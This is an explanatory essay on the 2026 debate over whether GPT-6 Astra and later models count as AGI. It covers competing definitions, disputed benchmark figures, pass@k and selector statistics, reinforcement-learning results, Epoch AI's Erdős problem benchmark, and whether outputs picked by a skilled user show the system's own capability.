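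The second point also needs a definition. Marcus had helped develop one, the ten-domain framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, and an independent score for Astra on that framework would test his claim. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts by using ten requirements from a bet instead. It considers several of them closer to superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond human ones. The accusation would be stronger if Astra had already met the earlier definition, but Forrester does not show that it had.

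Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, took AGI to mean matching all human cognitive capabilities. He told Information Age he was very confident that researchers could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, a prediction that can be tested.

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, did not believe that Astra was AGI, because no definition or measure was stable enough to support the judgement. That is a better reason to withhold a verdict than to give a negative one, since if nobody can say what would count as AGI, the evidence cannot show that Astra is not AGI either.

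The ARC Prize Foundation's definition of AGI requires a system to learn any human skill as efficiently as people do. The foundation ran its own test of Astra on ARC-AGI-3. About 500 members of the public had played the test's games, and the human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This result contradicted the foundation's prediction that people would remain more efficient than machines.

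Even so, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* states that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The result supports the part of the definition about efficiency, but only in games with fixed rules and goals. It provides little evidence about "any skill". The foundation had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result.

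AGI Society assessed Astra against several tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, the review concluded that the published evidence does not yet support a claim of AGI. The review distinguishes direct tests of Astra from estimates and results for earlier systems, and marks abilities for which it found no comparable test. Astra may have these untested abilities, so the review does not rule out that it would pass.

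### How can an AGI be "barely competent"?

Forrester published its definition in August 2025, so it can't fairly be accused of inventing one to fit Astra. Forrester defines AGI as software that can autonomously pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expects AGI to arrive in stages, beginning with "competent" and "independent".

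On these criteria, Forrester found Astra strong at building tools, barely adequate at learning and weak at collaboration. Astra could learn during a session, but what it learned was lost when the session ended. It could clarify a goal by asking questions, but it could not build the shared understanding that a colleague acquires over months.

A "competent" AGI, the firm's first stage, only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, whereas the firm's definition of AGI requires autonomous work across domains. A system can therefore reach the first stage of AGI without being AGI by that definition. Calling the first stage a stage on the way to AGI would avoid the contradiction.

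According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote its own software libraries to solve the games in a separate set-up that gave it a place to run code. Forrester describes this as if it had happened in the main test. Human players had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats results from the separate set-up as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### What did people say later in the year?

By early November, attention had moved to newer models. The business school professor Ethan Mollick assessed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defined AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs. His verdict was "almost", or "Jagged AGI", because the model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

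Mollick's examples are stronger evidence of unaided ability than a proof that people selected. He asked the model for the most impressive thing he could share with people at the launch, and it chose to make a video, which it produced from that single prompt with no feedback. It also turned a small keyboard into a game console and wrote six games for it on the first try.

In a third test, Mollick asked Fable for a business that would make at least $20,000 a year while taking no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. This shows that Fable could research and set up a service, but not that enough customers would pay for it to make $20,000 a year. Readers also have to trust Mollick to report failures as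 fully as successes.

On 22 November, Elon Musk declared in a post that superintelligence, a level beyond AGI, had arrived. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, he was responding to discussion of an Anthropic researcher's announcement of having proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with Claude. Musk named no model and gave no evidence in the post. Yann LeCun replied that cars still could not drive themselves in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

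### Were they disagreeing about facts or about a word?

The table shows what each person or organisation was judging Astra, or another system, against.

| Source of the verdict | Verdict | Definition used |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman, September | Personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI | None clearly stated |
| Huang, March | AGI achieved | Fridman's: an AI can build a company worth $1 billion |
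| Huang, September | AGI has arrived | None |
| Marcus | Astra falls short | "Conventional" definitions; Expansión names none |
| Walsh | Sceptical | Matching all human cognitive capabilities |
| Johnson | Not AGI on the public evidence | None she considered stable enough |
| ARC Prize | Major progress, but no claim of AGI | Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a human |
| Forrester | AGI, but "barely competent" | Its own, with four stages |
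| AGI Society | Evidence insufficient | Several published frameworks |
| Mollick, on Claude Fable 5.2 | Almost AGI | Expert level at most intellectual computer tasks |
| Musk, on no named model | Superintelligence | None |

Some of the factual disputes were about OpenAI's figures. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune that the company had changed some results and was still changing others after the launch. Live Science gives two examples. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 98.6 per cent in a draft for journalists and 99.9 per cent on the live site. Its hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2.0 per cent and back.

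In the first change, OpenAI seems to have replaced the score for the "max" setting with the score for "high". Both scores appear in ARC Prize's results, for the same software with different amounts of reasoning. The "high" score happened to be the best of six, but all six lay between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent, so choosing the best made little difference here.

The change in the hallucination rate is more worrying, because one figure was less than half the other. Two Stanford doctoral researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed the shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests with small changes to find the highest score. This is a form of output selection in which people choose among whole test results instead of proofs.

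Astra did less well in an independent ranking than in OpenAI's own figures. Live Science reports that it scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined measure of general reasoning. OpenAI's previous model had the same score, and competitors including Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored higher. ARC Prize, however, saw a marked jump in ability over earlier models. Both results can be right because the two organisations ran different tests.

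Results on paid work are the most relevant to the Charter's definition. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3 per cent on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on a test of automating multi-step workflows. According to Live Science, it also ranked lower than its predecessor had on a test covering 44 occupations. These results do not establish that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Establishing that would require scores for human workers on the same tasks, and a wider range of jobs.

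Better testing could settle these points, but not the rest of the dispute, which is about what "AGI" means. Even if everyone agreed that Astra learns unfamiliar games efficiently, loses what it learned when the session ends, and completes fewer than half of the workflows it is given, Forrester could still call it a competent AGI, and Walsh could still say that it falls short of human cognition. LeCun's point about driving would count against a machine if AGI had to do everything people do, but Mollick's definition excludes driving.

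### Is human-level intelligence already here?

Seven months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in Nature that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. They reasoned that a person can be generally intelligent without mastering every subject or avoiding every mistake, and that people infer one another's intelligence from what they say and do because they can't observe it directly. Current models converse, solve problems and write competently across a wide range of subjects. If such behaviour is good evidence of general intelligence in a person, it should also be good evidence in a machine, unless there is a relevant difference.

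One reply is that good performance on some tasks is weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person. In people, abilities tend to come together, so a student who can explain calculus can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation. The same inference fails for language models such as GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage.

Chen and his co-authors could answer that a person with severe amnesia is still intelligent. This seems right, but being intelligent is a different standard from being able to do what people do. Someone with severe amnesia may reason brilliantly and still be unable to hold most jobs without help. The argument is stronger under the first standard than under the second, which is closer to the Charter's.

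The verdict also depends on what counts as memory. Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories inside the model or writes them on a scratchpad, as long as it can learn and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues would say some such arrangements hide a weakness. For an employer, Brockman's view is more sensible, provided the system keeps and uses the notes without someone organising them.

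The other reply is that people usually judge one another from many ordinary occasions, whereas the best-known evidence about AI often consists of its best results. Someone who saw only the user's one correct proof would infer far more mathematical ability than someone who saw all 50 attempts. The argument in Nature therefore needs evidence about typical performance, which exists for many tasks but not for every celebrated result.

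The argument shows that critics cannot reasonably require perfection, or expert ability in every field, before calling a system human-level. But it does not settle which weaknesses such a system may have or how often it must succeed.

### Should people stop using the term?

*The Relativity of AGI*, a paper from January 2026, argues that single-sentence definitions of AGI fail. To see how they can fail, suppose two testers agree that an AGI is "a system that succeeds at most cognitive tasks". The system they are testing succeeds at 90 per cent of self-contained tasks, but at only 20 per cent of tasks that depend on remembering last week's work.

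Both testers apply the same sentence correctly to the same system, but they use different samples of tasks. In the first sample, 80 per cent of the tasks are self-contained, so the system's overall success rate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20, or 76 per cent, and it passes. In the second, only 30 per cent are self-contained, so the rate is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20, or 41 per cent, and the system fails.

Besides a one-sentence definition of AGI, a tester has to specify the tasks, how much each one counts, the pass mark, and the time and help allowed. The verdict depends on these choices, but it can still be objective once they are made, just as speed can be measured objectively once a frame of reference is chosen. Some verdicts are also the same under any sensible choice of tasks, such as the verdict that the chess program Deep Blue was not an AGI.

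A June 2026 paper treats AGI as a contested concept. The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of "essentially contested concepts" in 1956 for terms such as "art" and "democracy". People agree that these are worth achieving but disagree about what they consist of, in ways that reflect their different values. AGI fits this description quite well. Johnson told Information Age that a definition based on economic value favours productivity over care, responsibility and ethical judgement. No experiment can determine whether she or OpenAI has the right priorities.

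If AGI is contested in this way, waiting for everyone to agree on a definition is probably futile, and a vote by experts would not end the argument. But people can still be wrong about contested concepts. No serious account of democracy includes absolute monarchy, and a person who declares that AGI has arrived may be wrong by their own definition. Because the term is contested, Huang has reason to say what he means by it.

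Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, would drop AGI as a goal and aim for specialised systems that adapt quickly to important tasks. LeCun applied much the same standard to Musk's claim when he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours. The case for specialised systems is strongest as engineering advice, because a hospital that needs a system to read scans gains little from its ability to write poetry. It is weaker as a prediction that useful systems will have to specialise, since Fable 5.2 made a video, games and a business plan for the same user.

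Measuring adaptation instead of generality would also leave much of the dispute unresolved. Astra adapted very efficiently to the games in ARC-AGI-3, but those results don't measure how quickly it could learn to drive. People would still have to decide whether a system has adapted to a task if it succeeds once in 50 attempts and a person has to pick out the successful one.

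## How much can choosing among outputs add?

A system that is usually wrong can still give a correct answer if someone asks it enough times. If each attempt at a problem has a 5 per cent chance of success, 50 attempts will include at least one correct answer about 92 per cent of the time. That answer is only useful if a person or program, called the selector, recognises it among the wrong ones.

### The chance of at least one success

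Let p be the probability that one attempt at a problem succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Researchers call the probability that at least one succeeds pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success (p = 0.05), the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds (k = 50) is 1 − (0.95)^50, or about 92 per cent. The chance is about 40 per cent with 10 attempts and 99 per cent with 100.

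Separate conversations with the same prompt are close to independent, because the software makes fresh random draws each time. But if the user rewords the request after each failure, p changes. If she sets the temperature near zero, the 50 attempts are mostly copies of one another, so the later ones add little. A higher temperature makes the attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to work. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 when it had a single attempt and at 0.8 when it had 100.

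Differences in difficulty between problems matter more. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It solves problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27 per cent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96 per cent of them at least once in ten attempts. The measured rates for each problem imply only 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Extra attempts are wasted on those problems and on the ones it solves every time.

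Chen and colleagues give three programming problems that their model, Codex, solved in 90, 17 and 0.5 per cent of attempts. In 100 independent attempts, it would almost certainly solve each of the first two at least once, but would have only a 39 per cent chance of solving the third. The three rates average 36 per cent, and anyone who used that average to calculate the chance of success in 100 attempts would wrongly predict near-certain success on all three.

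This also explains why benchmark scores tend to rise slowly at large k. On a single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks by the same factor with each extra attempt. Across a benchmark, though, the problems still unsolved are increasingly those with tiny success rates. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), if there are enough such problems, the number left unsolved falls as a power law. For instance, each tenfold increase in attempts might halve it.

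### Estimating pass@k from a sample

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k from results. Chen and colleagues supplied what became the standard method. If c out of n attempts at a problem are correct, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts, two are correct, and she wants pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 56 of them include neither correct one. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78 per cent.

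Chen and colleagues showed that the estimate is biased if we use the shortcut of taking 2/10 as the value of p and calculating 1 − (0.8)^5, which gives 67 per cent. To get stable figures for k up to 100, they generated 200 attempts at each of the 164 problems in their HumanEval set and averaged the estimates.

For the user with one correct proof in 50 attempts, the formula gives a pass@1 of 2 per cent, a pass@25 of 50 per cent and a pass@50 of 100 per cent. The last figure means little, because the estimate for a problem can only be 0 or 100 per cent when n equals k. She would need several more batches of 50 to estimate how often a batch contains a correct proof.

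The estimate also assumes that she decided on 50 attempts beforehand. If she had planned to stop at her first correct proof, her observed success rate would tend to be too high, because a lucky early success would have ended the count. If many users stopped this way with a system whose true rate was 2 per cent, their observed rates would average about 8 per cent.

Companies still report success over several attempts. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, cites a score of 99.2 per cent "within four attempts" from OpenAI's launch figures for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what compiled software does. If attempts are independent, the average success rate for a single attempt could be anywhere from 70 to 99.2 per cent, so someone who asked once could see the model fail up to 30 per cent of the time.

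### Succeeding every time

Some uses need every attempt to succeed. The probability that k independent attempts are all correct is pass^k:

pass^k = p^k

A system that is right 90 per cent of the time gets eight in a row right with probability (0.9)^8, or 43 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of eight successes, it would have to be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

| Success rate in one attempt | At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Eight successes in eight (pass^8) |
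|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 92% |

The last three systems have nearly the same pass@8, although an employer would notice the difference between them within a day. An average can mislead here too, but in the other direction. A system that always solves half its problems and solves each of the others 80 per cent of the time has an average of 90 per cent but a pass^8 of 58 per cent.

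The GDELT Project's blog post *AGI & LLM Reasoning* shows why a striking result is worth repeating. Shown a picture from a Russian news broadcast about the sabotage of the Nord Stream pipelines, a model connected it to the "Great Game" and a long Russian struggle with the West. A researcher who saw the output called it a sign of AGI. On a second run, the model took the Russian phrase for "Great Game" to be the name of an organisation with a website. On a third, it correctly identified the phrase as the name of the talk show.

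The post proposes that benchmark testers run each prompt five times and count a pass only if all five answers are right. A system with a 90 per cent success rate would pass 59 per cent of the time. The post's standard for deciding whether an ability is real is only that most runs succeed, which the same system would meet 99 per cent of the time. Requiring five out of five makes sense for a system that handles invoices, but less sense for one that looks for proofs of unsolved conjectures, where one correct proof is enough and failures waste only time and money.

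### When the selector makes mistakes

Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the score of an "oracle" that already knows the tests and picks the best attempt. Real selectors reject some correct outputs and accept some wrong ones.

Suppose 5 per cent of a system's outputs are correct, and a selector accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are correct and the selector accepts 45 of them. It also accepts 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 45 of the 140 accepted outputs, or 32 per cent, are correct. In general, if the selector accepts correct outputs with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, the correct share of what it accepts is

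tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

More attempts do not improve this share. They only make it more likely that the selector will accept something. Iyengar multiplies the two probabilities to get the chance that a selector who picks at random among the accepted outputs ends up with a correct one. With the same figures, the results are:

| Attempts | At least one is correct | The selector picks a correct one |
|---|---|---|
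| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 32% |

In this example, accepting fewer wrong outputs helps much more than accepting more correct ones. If the selector accepted every correct output, the limit would rise only from 32 to 34 per cent. If it accepted 1 per cent of wrong outputs rather than 10 per cent, the limit would be 83 per cent. The original selector does worse when the system is weaker. If the system is right half the time, 90 per cent of the outputs the selector accepts are correct, but if the system is right once in 200 attempts, only 4 per cent are.

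In the first Codex results, a version called Codex-S solved 37.7 per cent of the HumanEval problems in one attempt. When the researchers used the benchmark's own tests to pick from 100 attempts, it solved 77.5 per cent. When they instead picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5 per cent, a gain of about 7 percentage points compared with 40 from using the tests.

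Tests written by people can also accept wrong answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the ordinary HumanEval tests to choose programs, then checked the chosen programs with a stricter set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first tests but failed the second. Some did this so often that even with unlimited attempts they could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

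Stroebl and colleagues also subtracted points for each wrong program that the tests accepted. Even when they subtracted nothing for the attempts themselves, the best number of attempts was often below ten. A problem that needs many attempts is usually hard, so a program that passes its tests after 100 failures is more likely to be wrong. This is a reason for the user to be more careful with her one proof in 50 than with a proof from a system that usually succeeds, unless she can check it reliably.

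### Measuring a choice in bits

Information theory can measure how much a selector decides. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of 50 finished outputs conveys at most log₂ 50 bits, or about 5.6. Five yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 32 outputs, so identifying one of 50 can take six answers, which are enough for up to 64.

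Choosing one output from 50 attempts can make any kind of output at most 50 times as likely as it was in a single attempt. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a theorem, even the best mathematician has at most a one-in-20,000 chance of finding a proof among 50 attempts.

Choosing along the way is far more powerful. Suppose a proof has 20 sentences, and the system offers eight versions of each sentence and continues from the one the user picks. Each pick conveys up to log₂ 8, or 3 bits, so the 20 picks convey up to 60 bits. The user has steered the system to one of about 10^18 possible texts by reading only 160 sentences.

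Suppose a system is writing a 20-sentence proof, and each new sentence has a 50 per cent chance of being right if everything before it is right. The system then writes the whole proof correctly about once in a million attempts. A perfect selector choosing from 50 finished proofs raises the chance of getting a correct one to about one in 20,000, while a perfect selector choosing from eight versions of every sentence raises it to 92 per cent. A published transcript containing only the chosen sentences would look as if the system had written the proof in one go.

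A choice that conveys few bits can still be hard to make. "Is this proof correct?" has a one-bit answer, but an expert may need weeks to find it. Bits measure how far a choice narrows the options, not how much the selector has to know. If the user had picked one of her 50 proofs at random, she would have narrowed the options just as far, but with only a 2 per cent chance of publishing the correct one. She used her mathematical education to choose correctly, and the count in bits does not include that knowledge, so the count alone cannot settle whether the gain from choosing belongs to the system.

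### How far have repeated attempts taken weak models?

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had language models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times on several mathematics and programming benchmarks. The models are now old, but the study still clearly shows how much difference a selector makes.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 per cent in one attempt and 56 per cent within 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent in one attempt. If each attempt had the same 15.9 per cent chance of success on every bug, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, so the chance must have varied greatly from bug to bug.

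Repeated attempts could also be cheap. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 per cent of the bugs and cost $10.80 in total, while one attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 per cent and cost $51.

These figures rely on the benchmark's own tests to identify a correct fix, and a programmer with a new bug may have no such test. For 11.3 per cent of the bugs, the same program could pass the tests once and fail them another time, but Brown and colleagues got similar results after removing those bugs.

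On MATH, no proof checker or test suite was available to choose the answer. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one answer was correct for 82.9 per cent of the problems. With 10,000 attempts, this rose to 98.4 per cent, but the share of problems for which the best automatic method picked a correct answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since MATH is graded only on the final answer. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers on an easier benchmark and found it sound in more than 90 per cent of cases. That is reassuring for ordinary problems, but less so for extreme cases such as Pythia-160M, a tiny model whose score on MATH rose from 0.27 to 57 per cent with 10,000 attempts. On competitive programming problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely to pass, every Pythia model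 they tried still scored zero after 10,000 attempts.

### Can more attempts reverse a ranking?

Suppose one model always solves 40 out of 100 problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 90 problems on any one attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first solves 40 and the second averages 4.5. With 50 attempts and a perfect selector, the first still solves 40 and the second averages about 83. It would be misleading to call either model better without saying how many attempts it gets.

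Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a reversal of this kind in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after reinforcement learning. In this training, a program checks a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of output that were correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts at each problem on one mathematics benchmark, a base model solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version.

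Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without giving them new reasoning abilities. In effect, the training did some of the selector's work in advance. To check whether the base models were only guessing, they also examined 25 hard problems from a school-level benchmark, all of which a base model had answered correctly at least once. The model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them.

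Later studies dispute how general the result is. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues checked few problems by hand, so lucky guesses could explain part of the reversal. They are a less likely explanation for the similar results on programming, where code has to pass a set of tests.

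Other researchers looked for tasks that the base model could not do at all. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model solved none of a family of puzzles when given 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after staged training. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a model that failed the harder mazes with 512 attempts but solved some after training. A base model might succeed with millions of attempts, as random typing eventually would, but nobody could use it that way. These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities in any practical sense.

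*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) even found the opposite reversal on one category of tasks that required tools. The trained model did slightly worse with one attempt, 33.5 per cent against 36.3, but four percentage points better with 64. This fits a limit that Yue and colleagues had acknowledged. They suggested that training through repeated interaction with an environment might extend a model's capabilities, an effect they had not found in their own work.

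A fall in the total can also hide gains. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), ordinary training makes some problems newly solvable within 256 attempts and others no longer solvable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that such training sometimes raised pass@256 and sometimes lowered it, with a slight fall on average. The original claim that trained models remain bounded by their base models was therefore too broad. But the reversal does occur, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that it happens because training commits a model to a wrong approach on some problems.

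### Repeated attempts at unsolved problems

A more recent test, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses 68 conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them. Models have to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. The software can therefore pick out a correct proof from many failed attempts almost without error.

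Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each with one attempt per conjecture and a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68, and the other four models settled none. Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra settled five conjectures at least once:

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
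|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Larger budgets may explain much of the rise from two problems settled to five. Astra settled problems 74 and 126 every time, so choosing among attempts added nothing there. Every success on the other three problems cost more than $300, so these results don't show that more attempts at the original budget would have settled any of them.

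One of these successes came during the benchmark run. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra's prices were not yet public, so the software estimated the model's spending from an older model's prices and let Astra spend nearly twice the intended amount. Astra disproved problem 1 at a true cost of $405, so they left the result out of the score. Had they counted it, Astra would have scored three out of 68 on the same single attempts.

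The 172 failures show that a single average success rate would be misleading. If Astra had had a 5 per cent chance in each of those attempts, the chance of it failing every time would have been about one in 6,800. A few of the 56 conjectures could still have reasonable success rates, since Astra would fail three times in a row 30 per cent of the time on a problem that it solves in a third of attempts. But for most of them, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is probably far below the 92 per cent in the textbook calculation.

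The extra successes were also expensive. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each conjecture settled, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000. The three additional solutions therefore cost at least $65,000 each, counting failed attempts. The prices in the table cover only the successful attempts.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI lists outside solutions separately and does not count them in any model's score. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator" because a success rate cannot be calculated without the number of failed attempts.

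## Do outputs chosen by a skilled user count as the system's own capability?

The user's published proof shows that the system can produce a correct proof of her theorem in about 50 attempts. Whether the system can prove the theorem depends on whether proving includes knowing which attempt worked. Some people credit the system with the capability because it wrote the proof. Others say the user supplied an essential part by recognising the correct proof. Still others attribute the capability to the user and the system together.

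### The system wrote it, so the system can do it

The argument for crediting the system starts from the claim that the model must have produced the proof, because the user could not prove the theorem herself.

In 2020, after experimenting with OpenAI's model GPT-3, the essayist Gwern Branwen made a more general argument, which he summarized as "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". When GPT-3 failed at a task, he argued, the tester might have written a poor prompt, given too few examples or had bad luck with the random sampling, so the failure was only weak evidence that the model lacked the ability. A success was much stronger evidence that the model had it, because it is hard to get difficult things right by accident. He compared this to an IQ test, which a sulking child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly ace by luck.

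Branwen gave some good examples of how GPT-3's results depended on the way it was tested. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had looked for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong, but they used it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it answered half of them correctly. On a standard test of word meanings, GPT-3 first scored below chance, but better prompts raised its score above 70 per cent.

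People can also select outputs to make a system look bad. In the discussion of *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, one commenter complained that critics like sharing bad samples even more than enthusiasts like sharing good ones. They added that a critic can set the temperature to zero and get the same wrong answer every time, even if the model would almost always find the right one by sampling several answers at a higher temperature and ranking them. The GDELT Project, by contrast, claims that some celebrated successes were the only good output in a long series, though it does not name any.

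A tester can avoid both kinds of selection by reporting everything. Ernest Davis did this with a prompt that allowed GPT-3 to answer "Yo be real" to nonsense and "I don't know" when it had no answer. GPT-3 sometimes dismissed meaningful questions as nonsense, and it answered "I don't know" to many easy ones. When the prompt did not suggest "I don't know", it answered those questions wrongly. Branwen was right that the wording matters, but Davis's full list also shows how often GPT-3 went wrong, which a single good answer cannot show.

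Defenders of the system also point out that a mathematician may discard many failed proofs before she finds one that works, and nobody says the final proof isn't hers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine lacks real competence whenever it works differently from a person. By this reasoning, a system shouldn't be denied credit just because writing 50 complete proofs side by side is an odd way to do mathematics.

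The comparison with the mathematician fails for a different reason. She decides for herself what to throw away, while the system discarded none of its 49 wrong proofs.

### A generator that can produce anything

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and gives every token in its vocabulary the same chance of coming next. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text, including any proof. If producing an output once were enough for a capability, UNIFORM could prove every provable theorem. Harding and Sharadin conclude that it has almost no abilities.

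A defender of the system might reply that nobody could wait for UNIFORM to succeed. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce a particular 200-token proof about once in 10^940 attempts. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim from "the system can produce a proof" to "the system can produce a proof within some practical number of attempts", which is incomplete unless the number is given.

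Branwen treated machine-written fiction and poetry as a problem of curation, and estimated how many samples a person would have to read to find one worth showing others.

| Generator | Samples for each one worth showing |
|---|---|
| Letters chosen at random | An astronomical number |
| Markov chain, which picks each word from the few before it | Up to millions |
| Small neural network trained on characters | Thousands |
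| GPT-2, largest version | 50 to 100 |
| GPT-3, with a good prompt | 3 to 5 |

The figures are rough, depend on Branwen's taste, and mix rates for pages of text with rates for poems. But other people can check and compare a rate, which they can't do with a vague claim about what a system can produce. By this measure, the user's system is about as good at proving her theorem as GPT-2 was at writing poems that Branwen liked.

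How much one success proves also depends on how easily a system without the ability could have got the same result. Flipping a coin gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question half the time, so a single right answer proves almost nothing. A correct proof of a previously unproved theorem is much better evidence, provided that no similar proof was in the training data.

The other half of Branwen's slogan is also too strong, because repeated failure can be good evidence that an ability is absent. Suppose a system fails 300 times in a row with the same prompt. If its success rate were 1 per cent, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so its rate with that prompt is probably lower. It might still succeed with a different prompt, but this becomes less likely as people try more prompts and they fail too.

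Branwen himself found evidence of this kind when he tested GPT-3 on parity, a task with only two possible answers, 0 and 1. The model gave the two answers almost equal probabilities, however many worked examples he put in the prompt. A user who picked out its correct outputs would be selecting from nearly random guesses.

### Clever Hans and his questioners

People who say that the user supplied part of the capability can cite Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed that he had taught the horse to calculate.

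The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that questioners unknowingly tensed slightly while they counted the taps and relaxed at the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when they relaxed.

This was an unusually pure case of output selection. When asked for three plus four, Hans tapped through the possible answers, starting from one, until the questioner unknowingly picked seven. He would have started the same way if asked for two plus nine, because the questioner did all the arithmetic.

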